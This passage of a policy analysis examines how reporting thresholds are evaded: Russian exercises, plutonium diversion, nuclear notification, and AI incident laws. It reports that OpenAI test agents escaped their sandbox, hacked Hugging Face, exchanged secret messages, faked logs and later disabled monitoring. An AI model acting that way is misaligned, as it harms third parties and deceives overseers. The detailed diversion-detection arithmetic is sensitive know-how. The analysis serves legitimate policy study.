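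NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called these snap exercises a way to avoid the duty to notify, and Russia replied that they broke no agreement, according to the International Business Times. Both could be right, since a state can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose by relying heavily on an exemption. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could meet some Western concerns without any new text by making the checks more open and holding major exercises under full observation.

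### The 12,700 troops of Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus hold the Zapad exercise every four years. For September 2017 they declared about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that requires observers. According to Belarus.by (2017), about 10,200 of these would be in Belarus, including some 3,000 Russians, which leaves about 2,500 in Russia. Belarus informed the other states on 2 August, 43 days before the start. Russia gave no notice of its own, citing the small number of troops exercising on its territory. Belarus invited observers from seven countries, but NATO said such efforts fell short, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Invites Observers To Monitor 'Zapad 2017' Exercises, But NATO Critical* (2017).

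Critics accused Russia of splitting one exercise into several. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary from a British defence institute, called this a standard trick and gave the example of autumn 2009, when Russia declared its exercises as three separate events, Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. In 2017 the commander of Russia's airborne troops said that his headquarters and three of his divisions would take part in Zapad, but Russia had not declared them as part of it. NATO made the same charge and added that Russia had made such splitting easier in 2014 by creating a separate northern military district, which put a boundary between major parts of its western exercises.

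*NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reported NATO's figure of nearly 100,000 troops for Zapad and the reply from Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, that the alliance was counting everything the Russian military did that month as part of the exercise. The chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, had given a more detailed defence of Kavkaz-2016, a southern exercise with 12,500 declared troops. He told TASS (2016) that more than 120,000 people had taken part, but at different times and across three military districts, with no more than 12,500 at once in the southern one. This fits the Document's wording, which counts the troops involved at any one time. However, *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2017) reports him as saying that the 12,500 were the troops who carried out live firing on designated ranges. The Document does not limit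 the count to those troops, so if that was his method, the count was too narrow.

After Zapad-2017, analysts reached very different totals. RUSI's *RDS Special* listed the units it could identify from official statements and other open sources, then estimated their strength. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, compared several estimates, including one by the American analyst Michael Kofman. The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* added up the exercises the two defence ministries had announced.

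| Source of the figure | Troops | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 | The official exercise |
| RUSI, declared areas | 23,000 | Units in the areas officially reserved for Zapad |
| The National Interest, linked exercises | 40,000 | Exercises at the same time and in the same scenario |
| Kofman, cited by Giles | 45,000 | Units in several military districts |
| RUSI, whole country | 48,000 | Units from Kaliningrad to Sakhalin |
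| NATO | 60,000–70,000 | Estimates by foreign analysts |
| NATO, reported by Nordwall | Nearly 100,000 | Troops from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine |
| The National Interest, all exercises | Nearly 150,000 | Every announced exercise, with some soldiers counted twice |

The estimate of 100,000 is poorly supported. Giles found no visible evidence for it, and senior NATO figures were already using it before the exercise began. RUSI's forecast of 65,000 to 70,000 was also too high. It included 19,000 to 20,000 airborne troops, as if the divisions would come at full strength, but the later list shows three divisional headquarters of about 250 people each and roughly 2,100 other airborne troops at the main ranges.

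The declared figure was probably too low even for the declared areas. The unit strengths in RUSI's list add up to more than 7,000 troops at the three Russian ranges the governments had named, compared with the 2,500 declared. Adding the 10,175 that Belarus reported on its own territory brings the total to more than 17,000, excluding troops elsewhere. RUSI's figures are estimates of unit strength, not a headcount, and RUSI wrote only of a "possible" violation. A Swedish observer interviewed for DW's *Zapad-2017* believed the official number, though he said an observer could not tell 12,700 troops from 13,061.

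It is harder to establish whether the other exercises belonged to Zapad. The best evidence that they did comes from Oleg Salyukov, the commander of Russia's ground forces, who would have known. He said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise", which had spread over many ranges. A shared scenario is weaker evidence, because an army may rehearse for the same war in many unrelated exercises. Giles warned that counting NATO's exercises this way would wrongly combine many small ones into a single huge operation. Settling the question would require the orders showing who commanded whom, which Russia has not published.

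Russia's record over several years supports the critics. Norberg and Simpson tabulated the troop numbers that its defence ministry declared for its main annual exercises. The ministry declared 11,920, 12,500 and 12,700 for the three held west of the Urals between 2013 and 2017. For exercises centred further east, it declared 155,000 in 2014, 95,000 in 2015 and 300,000 in 2018. Three cases are far too few for a bunching estimate, but the eastern exercises show what Russia declared where the threshold did not apply. Russia may have exaggerated the eastern numbers to impress other countries, and it announced 79,500 for a southern exercise in 2020. Even so, it very probably divided or undercounted some of its western exercises to keep observers away, though the evidence doesn't establish how large they really were.

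A gap between a public figure and a notified one proves little on its own. In 2017 Sweden notified about 12,400 troops for an exercise that the media put at 19,000 to 20,000, and the Swedish observer explained that the rules leave out the navy and air force. Russia has made similar accusations against NATO. Bushuev (2025), in *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, told the OSCE that Poland had notified about 8,000 troops for an exercise that a Polish minister put at 30,000. He also accused NATO of running several exercises at once under a single concept, as NATO had accused Russia of doing.

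For Zapad-2021, Russia's defence ministry announced about 200,000 participants, including about 12,800 in Belarus, again just under 13,000. By the next Zapad, in 2025, Russia no longer applied the Document and so had no threshold to stay under. President Putin claimed 100,000 participants, more than three times the 30,000 estimated by a Lithuanian vice-minister (Liang, 2025, *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*). Lithuanian intelligence put the number in Belarus at about 8,000.

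Other governments had few ways to respond while Russia still took part in the Vienna Document. A state has to accept only three inspections a year. Others may ask it to explain an unusual military activity and then call a meeting, as several did during the Russian build-ups near Ukraine in April and December 2021. In early 2022, nearly 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus for joint exercises that hid preparations for the invasion. Russia suspended the Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it in March.

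RUSI suggested in 2017 that Russia hid its non-compliance because it wanted to keep receiving information about other countries' forces. If so, the threat of losing that information led Russia to disguise its exercises but was too weak to make it open them to observation.

Reform proposals focused partly on the thresholds themselves. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) described a resolution to lower them. Before 2014 Russia proposed updates, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, and in 2019 Russia rejected a package from Germany and 33 other states. A lower threshold would have caught more exercises by honest states, but a state determined to evade it could still have split its exercises into smaller pieces, as depositors can with cash. A clearer test of when exercises count as one, like the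 aggregation clauses in national law, would have addressed the splitting directly.

### Plutonium removed a little at a time

Under nuclear safeguards, a state reports its stocks of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone into weapons. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A state could divert 8 kg all at once or a little each month. Specialists call the slower method protracted diversion.

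Inspectors look for missing material by balancing the accounts. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 70 kg by 1994. Inspectors therefore need an alarm level, and a thief who knows it can try to stay below it, as a bank customer keeps deposits below $10,000.

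Suppose the monthly material unaccounted for (MUF) has a standard deviation σ of 2 kg, the errors in different months are independent, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Each month's test must then have a probability of 0.95^(1/12), or 99.57%, of raising no alarm when nothing has been stolen. This requires a monthly alarm level of 2.63σ, or 5.26 kg. If someone steals 8 kg in one month, the test misses the theft only if measurement error lowers the measured MUF by more than 2.74 kg, so it detects the theft about 91% of the time.

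If the thief takes 0.67 kg in each of twelve months, the chance of an alarm in any one month is only about 1.1%. Over the year it is 1 − 0.989¹², or about 12%, not much above the 5% at a plant with no theft. The inspectors are more likely to detect the theft if they test the total for the year. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √12, or 6.9 kg, instead of 24 kg. The alarm level for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.645 × 6.9, or 11.4 kg, and a loss of 8 kg triggers an alarm about 31% of the time.

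| How the 8 kg leaves the plant | Alarm from a monthly test during the theft | Alarm from the yearly sum |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 91% | 31% |
| 2 kg a month for four months | 19% | 31% |
| 0.67 kg a month for twelve months | 12% | 31% |

The yearly sum is equally likely to detect a theft however the thief divides the material, but it is much worse than the monthly tests at catching a single large theft, and the alarm may come eleven months late. With these errors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the yearly sum has a 31% chance of detection. It is the best test for twelve equal thefts, so no other test with that false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher chance. The loss would have to reach about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing it.

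Real errors are correlated between months, which can make the error in the yearly sum smaller or larger. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If the plant overestimates it by 1 kg, MUF is 1 kg too low in the first month and 1 kg too high in the second, and the two errors cancel in the yearly sum. But a badly calibrated instrument may push MUF in the same direction every month. The next table keeps σ at 2 kg a month and the false-alarm rate at 5%, and changes only how the errors are correlated.

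| Errors in different months | Standard deviation of the yearly sum | Chance that the sum catches an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| All from stock measurements, which cancel | 2.0 kg | 99% |
| Independent | 6.9 kg | 31% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between any two months | 10.0 kg | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two months | 17.7 kg | 12% |

Most plants have a mixture of these errors, and inspectors have to know the mixture to set the alarm level correctly. If they assumed the errors were independent when the correlation was really 0.5, a plant that diverted nothing would set off the yearly alarm about 26% of the time instead of 5%. Better calibration can therefore help more than frequent measurement.

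A cumulative-sum test is a compromise between monthly and yearly testing. Each month the inspectors add the new MUF to a running total, subtract a small allowance k, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + MUFₜ − k).

Inspectors raise an alarm when S passes a set level. Suppose k is 1 kg, the level is 7 kg, and six months of MUF are 1, −2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 kg. The running totals are 0, 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8 kg, so the alarm comes in the sixth month. No single month came near 5.26 kg, and the plain sum of 11 kg would not have passed the yearly level of 11.4 kg. The resets let the test find the start of a run of losses, so inspectors don't have to guess it in advance. The test detects twelve equal thefts no better than the yearly sum does, but it is well suited to thefts that last a few months and can raise the alarm while the theft is still going on. A lasting calibration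 error would also push the running total up, so statisticians first subtract the part of each month's figure that earlier months predict.

None of these tests works if the state falsifies the accounts. A government that removes 8 kg and overstates its closing stock by 8 kg has a MUF of zero. Inspectors therefore weigh containers and take samples themselves, and they use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. Here, splitting a diversion into several removals raises the risk of discovery, as splitting a deposit can. If each removal carries an independent 5% risk of discovery, twelve removals carry a 46% risk. Adding the yearly test raises the chance of detection to about 63%, assuming the two are independent.

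Inspectors can also find evidence that doesn't depend on measuring quantities. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two sites where inspectors might have settled the matter. The IAEA could not compel access, and in April 1993 it reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

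### A nuclear accident rule without a number

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not tell other countries until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. The duty applies when an accident has caused, or is likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

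The Convention doesn't specify an amount of radioactivity, a dose or a number of hours. The country where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to its neighbours, and may have strong reasons to decide it couldn't. So other governments can't show a breach by comparing a measurement with a limit, as a bank examiner can with a deposit.

In return, a government can't avoid the duty to notify by dividing a release into smaller ones or by stopping its estimate just short of a limit. It must also give notice when a dangerous release is only likely, before anyone has measured it. A single limit would have been hard to choose in any case, because the danger to a neighbour depends on the substances released, the wind and the rain. The International Health Regulations also rely on judgement for most outbreaks, but include a short list of diseases that states must always report.

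In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from nuclear fuel. Later research traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state gave notice of an accident. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it. French scientists estimated the amount released from measurements hundreds of kilometres away. If there had been a numeric limit, other governments could have compared that estimate with it, although Russia could still have denied being the source.

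## What AI incident laws require, and the 2026 hack that fell below the line

The lawmakers who wrote the first AI incident laws combined bright-line rules with standards. They set numeric thresholds for deaths and damage, as the Treasury did for cash, and relied on judgement for dangerous events that hurt nobody, as governments did for nuclear accidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to report every "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The EU's AI Act has a broader category, the "serious incident". Some of the reporting triggers concern a model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine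 how it turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Rule and event | Unit | Quantity measured | Number | Clock | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: someone accesses, changes or steals weights without permission | One incident | People killed or injured | One | 15 days from discovery | Frontier developer |
| SB 53: a catastrophic risk comes about | "A single incident" | People killed or seriously injured, or property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | 15 days from discovery | Frontier developer |
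| SB 53: loss of control of a model | One incident | People killed or injured | One | 15 days from discovery | Frontier developer |
| SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | One incident | Increase in catastrophic risk | None, but the increase must be material | 15 days from discovery | Frontier developer |
| RAISE Act: the same four events | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief | Frontier developer |
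| EU AI Act, Article 55: serious incident with a leading general-purpose model | One incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | One person for death or health, otherwise none | "Without undue delay" | Provider of the model |
| EU code of practice: the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | One incident | As in Article 55, plus the breach itself | As in Article 55 | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | Providers that signed the code |
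| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incident with a high-risk system | One incident | As in Article 55 | As in Article 55 | 2 to 15 days from awareness | Provider of the system |

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the harms listed for Article 55. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine model providers for breaking it until 2 August 2026. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which OpenAI and most of its main competitors have signed, sets fixed deadlines for Article 55's requirement to report "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

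Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

### Reading California's definition

SB 53 counts property damage in only one of its four incident categories. In AGORA's archive copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53* (2025), the model-weights category covers only incidents that result in "death or bodily injury". If a thief stole a model and used it to destroy company records worth $200 million, without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category. The catastrophic category counts property damage only above $1 billion and excludes a fall in a company's share value.

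Summaries of the law disagree on this point, probably because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in the part that protects whistleblowers, adds "damage to, or loss of, property" to the weights category. That part protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, so its definition affects which employees are protected but not what the company must report.

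Summaries also differ on the casualty threshold. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths. The enacted text counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would pass its threshold, though it would fall far short of the one the analysis described.

The size of the harm is not enough on its own. The model must also have contributed materially to it by doing one of three things:

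- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 is less clear about how much harm must actually occur. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm that could follow, and requires developers to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model helps someone release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people but seriously injures 12. On the most natural reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialised, so the developer has nothing to report in this category. A regulator could argue that any harm counts once a danger of that size has begun to materialise. The statute doesn't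 settle which reading is right, but the first would keep the state from hearing about a narrowly avoided catastrophe.

The deception category differs in that nobody needs to be hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers often test whether a model will deceive them, and without the first condition they would have to report many of the tests in which it did. The second condition is a standard that the developer is the first to apply.

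### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is 72 hours. The developer must report within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has.

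New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had wanted to follow California. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed a 15-day reporting deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place, but legislators negotiated the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test. The rewritten act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, kept both (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

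New York's reasonable-belief test probably matters more than the 12-day difference in deadlines. In California, a developer that suspects an incident but is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered one. In New York, it may already be late, because the reporting period can start when it knows facts that support a reasonable belief, even if it has not concluded that an incident occurred.

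The penalties are small for the companies they apply to. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states penalise only large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile, F would be too low to deter a company that expected a report to lead to lawsuits or new restrictions.

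### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. On 16 July it published an account of the attack, which consisted of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

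On 10 August, a state Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Category in SB 53 | How the attack compares | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights accessed, changed or stolen | No known theft or change of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
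| Catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human supervision, by models that had escaped their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI had lost control of the agents | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

The agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which legislators had included in their definition of catastrophic risk. The attack fell outside the catastrophic and loss-of-control categories only because it hurt nobody and did too little damage.

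The deception category is harder to rule out. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in this category, and only if they are designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, but it did not ask them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

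In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is a deceptive technique, and if the agents did it to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluation exclusion may not apply.

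OpenAI could reply that a hacking test encourages a model to cover its tracks, so the test did elicit this behaviour. It could also deny that the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, since the models were trying to cheat on a test. The second argument is weaker, because an AI system that attacks strangers to cheat on a test might attack them for other reasons. Snow testified before the investigators published their findings, so his answer doesn't show how the state would have judged the faked logs.

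The attack is best described as exposing a gap in the law's coverage. The state's emergency office said that no report was due, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI designed, described or timed its test to avoid one. Even if a court later found that the deception category applied, missing a report that the responsible agency also thought unnecessary would not be evasion.

OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The code of practice lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days, even if no one is injured. But the AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing models before release, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI may have been required to notify the authorities, or it may have done so as a precaution. Either way, OpenAI had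 a reason to report the incident under the EU's wording that it didn't have under California's.

### The state's defence and its critics

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable. The theft of an AI company's payroll data, for example, is an ordinary crime, and an office that watches for catastrophic AI risks would learn little from it.

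In this case, however, the AI system was the attacker. A duty to report any model that breaks into an outside company's systems without being told to would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the payroll theft. The state's answer explains why the law has a limit but not why the limit requires an injury.

Critics also point to the law's purpose. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that prompt reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before governments decide how to regulate them. If a report is required only after someone is hurt, much of that evidence comes too late. The report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

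The law does provide earlier sources of information. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Employees who manage these risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger even if no reportable incident has occurred. The state's page for the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also links to a portal where the public can report critical safety incidents. But the summaries contain the developer's own assessment, an employee takes a personal risk by speaking up, and a member of the public would usually have to learn of an incident first.

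GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of the most serious cases. These investigations may matter as much as a lower threshold, because an SB 53 report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the law had covered the attack, the state could have received a few paragraphs with less information than OpenAI soon published.

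The METR and Redwood investigation went much further, but OpenAI limited its scope. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. Requiring companies to report more kinds of events would not have answered that question unless someone outside OpenAI could also examine the records.

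The lack of a legal duty to report this attack probably made little difference to how soon the public heard about it. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its account, its report would have been due on 31 July. OpenAI made its public announcement ten days before that. But Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and chosen to publish, and a reporting duty matters more when the victim doesn't notice an attack or doesn't disclose it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

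State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's text supports his claim. It would have required developers to report a powerful model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if the episode demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. A developer could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, so reporting would have depended initially on the company's judgement rather than on a count of injuries.

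### What changed by December 2026

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. This is some evidence that the company didn't see its freedom from reporting as an advantage worth defending. But supporting a stronger law commits the company to little until legislators propose a specific trigger. A statewide rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may have incidents to report. Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta also disclosed incidents.

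Merken and Scarcella wrote in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Reuters, 16 September 2026) that developers had no broad duty under US law to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. The four-day rule for material cyber incidents covers only listed companies and exists to protect their shareholders. If the agents had taken personal data covered by state breach laws, Hugging Face, as the victim, would ordinarily have had to notify the people affected. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to make AI companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

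In September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. His office had defended SB 53 by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law requires regular review of only some of its definitions. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of the models and companies covered. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and it can only recommend changes. The legislature would have to pass a new law to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

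California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which depends on SB 53's figures for deaths and damage. A company can therefore stay below a reporting threshold and still face a lawsuit over the same event, which could cost it far more than the $1 million penalty for failing to report.

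The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. No court has tested these claims yet, and the 80 cases may range from trivial to serious. But because the loss-of-control category has an injury threshold, every one of them could have gone unreported as long as nobody was hurt.

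One of OpenAI's later disclosures comes closer to SB 53's deception category. According to Boone, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Internal use is not an evaluation, so the exclusion for tests would probably not apply. Whether OpenAI had to file a report depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't check whether it filed one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

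Newsom's advisers delivered their recommendations two days after the lawsuit, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the help of four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these proposals:

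- expanded reporting of safety incidents
- independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models, with power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

Independent testing could give the state information that doesn't depend on the developer's decision to report. A shutdown power would also make prompt reports more valuable, because an official can't stop an AI model without knowing that it has escaped. But the same power gives a developer more to lose by reporting, which raises C, the cost of a report in the formal model. The state would then need a higher penalty or a better chance of detection to keep reports coming. The effect of "expanded" reporting depends on how a reportable incident is defined, and the announcement doesn't give a new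 definition. For example, a requirement to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered the Hugging Face attack, while a lower threshold for deaths or damage might not have.

Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no reportable incidents or developers failed to report them. New York's act takes effect the same day, with a shorter deadline but the same injury and damage requirements that kept the Hugging Face attack out of California's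 reports.

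## Compute, revenue and chip limits: staying outside the covered group

SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require incident reports only about large models. A company whose models all fall below the size limit normally does not have to report incidents under these rules, even if one of its models causes a death. It has no need to split, relabel or delay an incident, because its duty to report depends on how it trained the model. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires incident reports about high-risk systems, regardless of model size.

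The main measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote New York's RAISE Act, uses the same figure. The EU's limit is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk".

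| Limit | Where it applies | What a developer below it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | California, New York | All the duties of a frontier developer, including incident reports |
| $500 million in annual revenue | California, New York | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and penalties, but not incident reports |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU | The duties for systemic-risk models, including incident reports, unless the Commission designates the model |

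The revenue limit therefore affects enforcement more than the duty to report. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue must still report, but F is zero for it in the earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile.

Coverage also depends on the model involved. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models and encourages them for smaller ones, so even the largest developer does not have to report an incident caused by a model it trained below the compute limit.

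### Whose revenue and whose compute

A company can't avoid the revenue limit by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary, because both states add up the revenue of all companies under common control. Both use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028. Holding revenue down to stay under the limit would rarely make sense. A developer expecting $600 million would have to turn away $100 million in sales to avoid some paperwork and the risk of a $1 million penalty, so firms are less likely to bunch just below this limit than below the limits on public float.

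California's legislature excluded many companies from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute limit from the bill. The companies excluded by these changes are in a coverage gap.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little to sell. A federal draft discussed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would add a revenue threshold to the definition of "frontier developer", which could exempt such a laboratory from incident reporting altogether. The FRONTIER Act, a bill summarised in *frontier act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would instead set its higher tiers by how much a company and its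 affiliates spend on AI development over 36 months. A company would find it harder to keep that figure low while training a large model.

Legislators blocked the simplest way of splitting up training compute to stay under the threshold. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications together with that of the original run. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ to the same model has therefore trained a frontier model.

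The result may differ if another company does the later training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", so a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute probably doesn't qualify. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could cover two companies that deliberately split a training run. SB 53's own definitions contain nothing similar.

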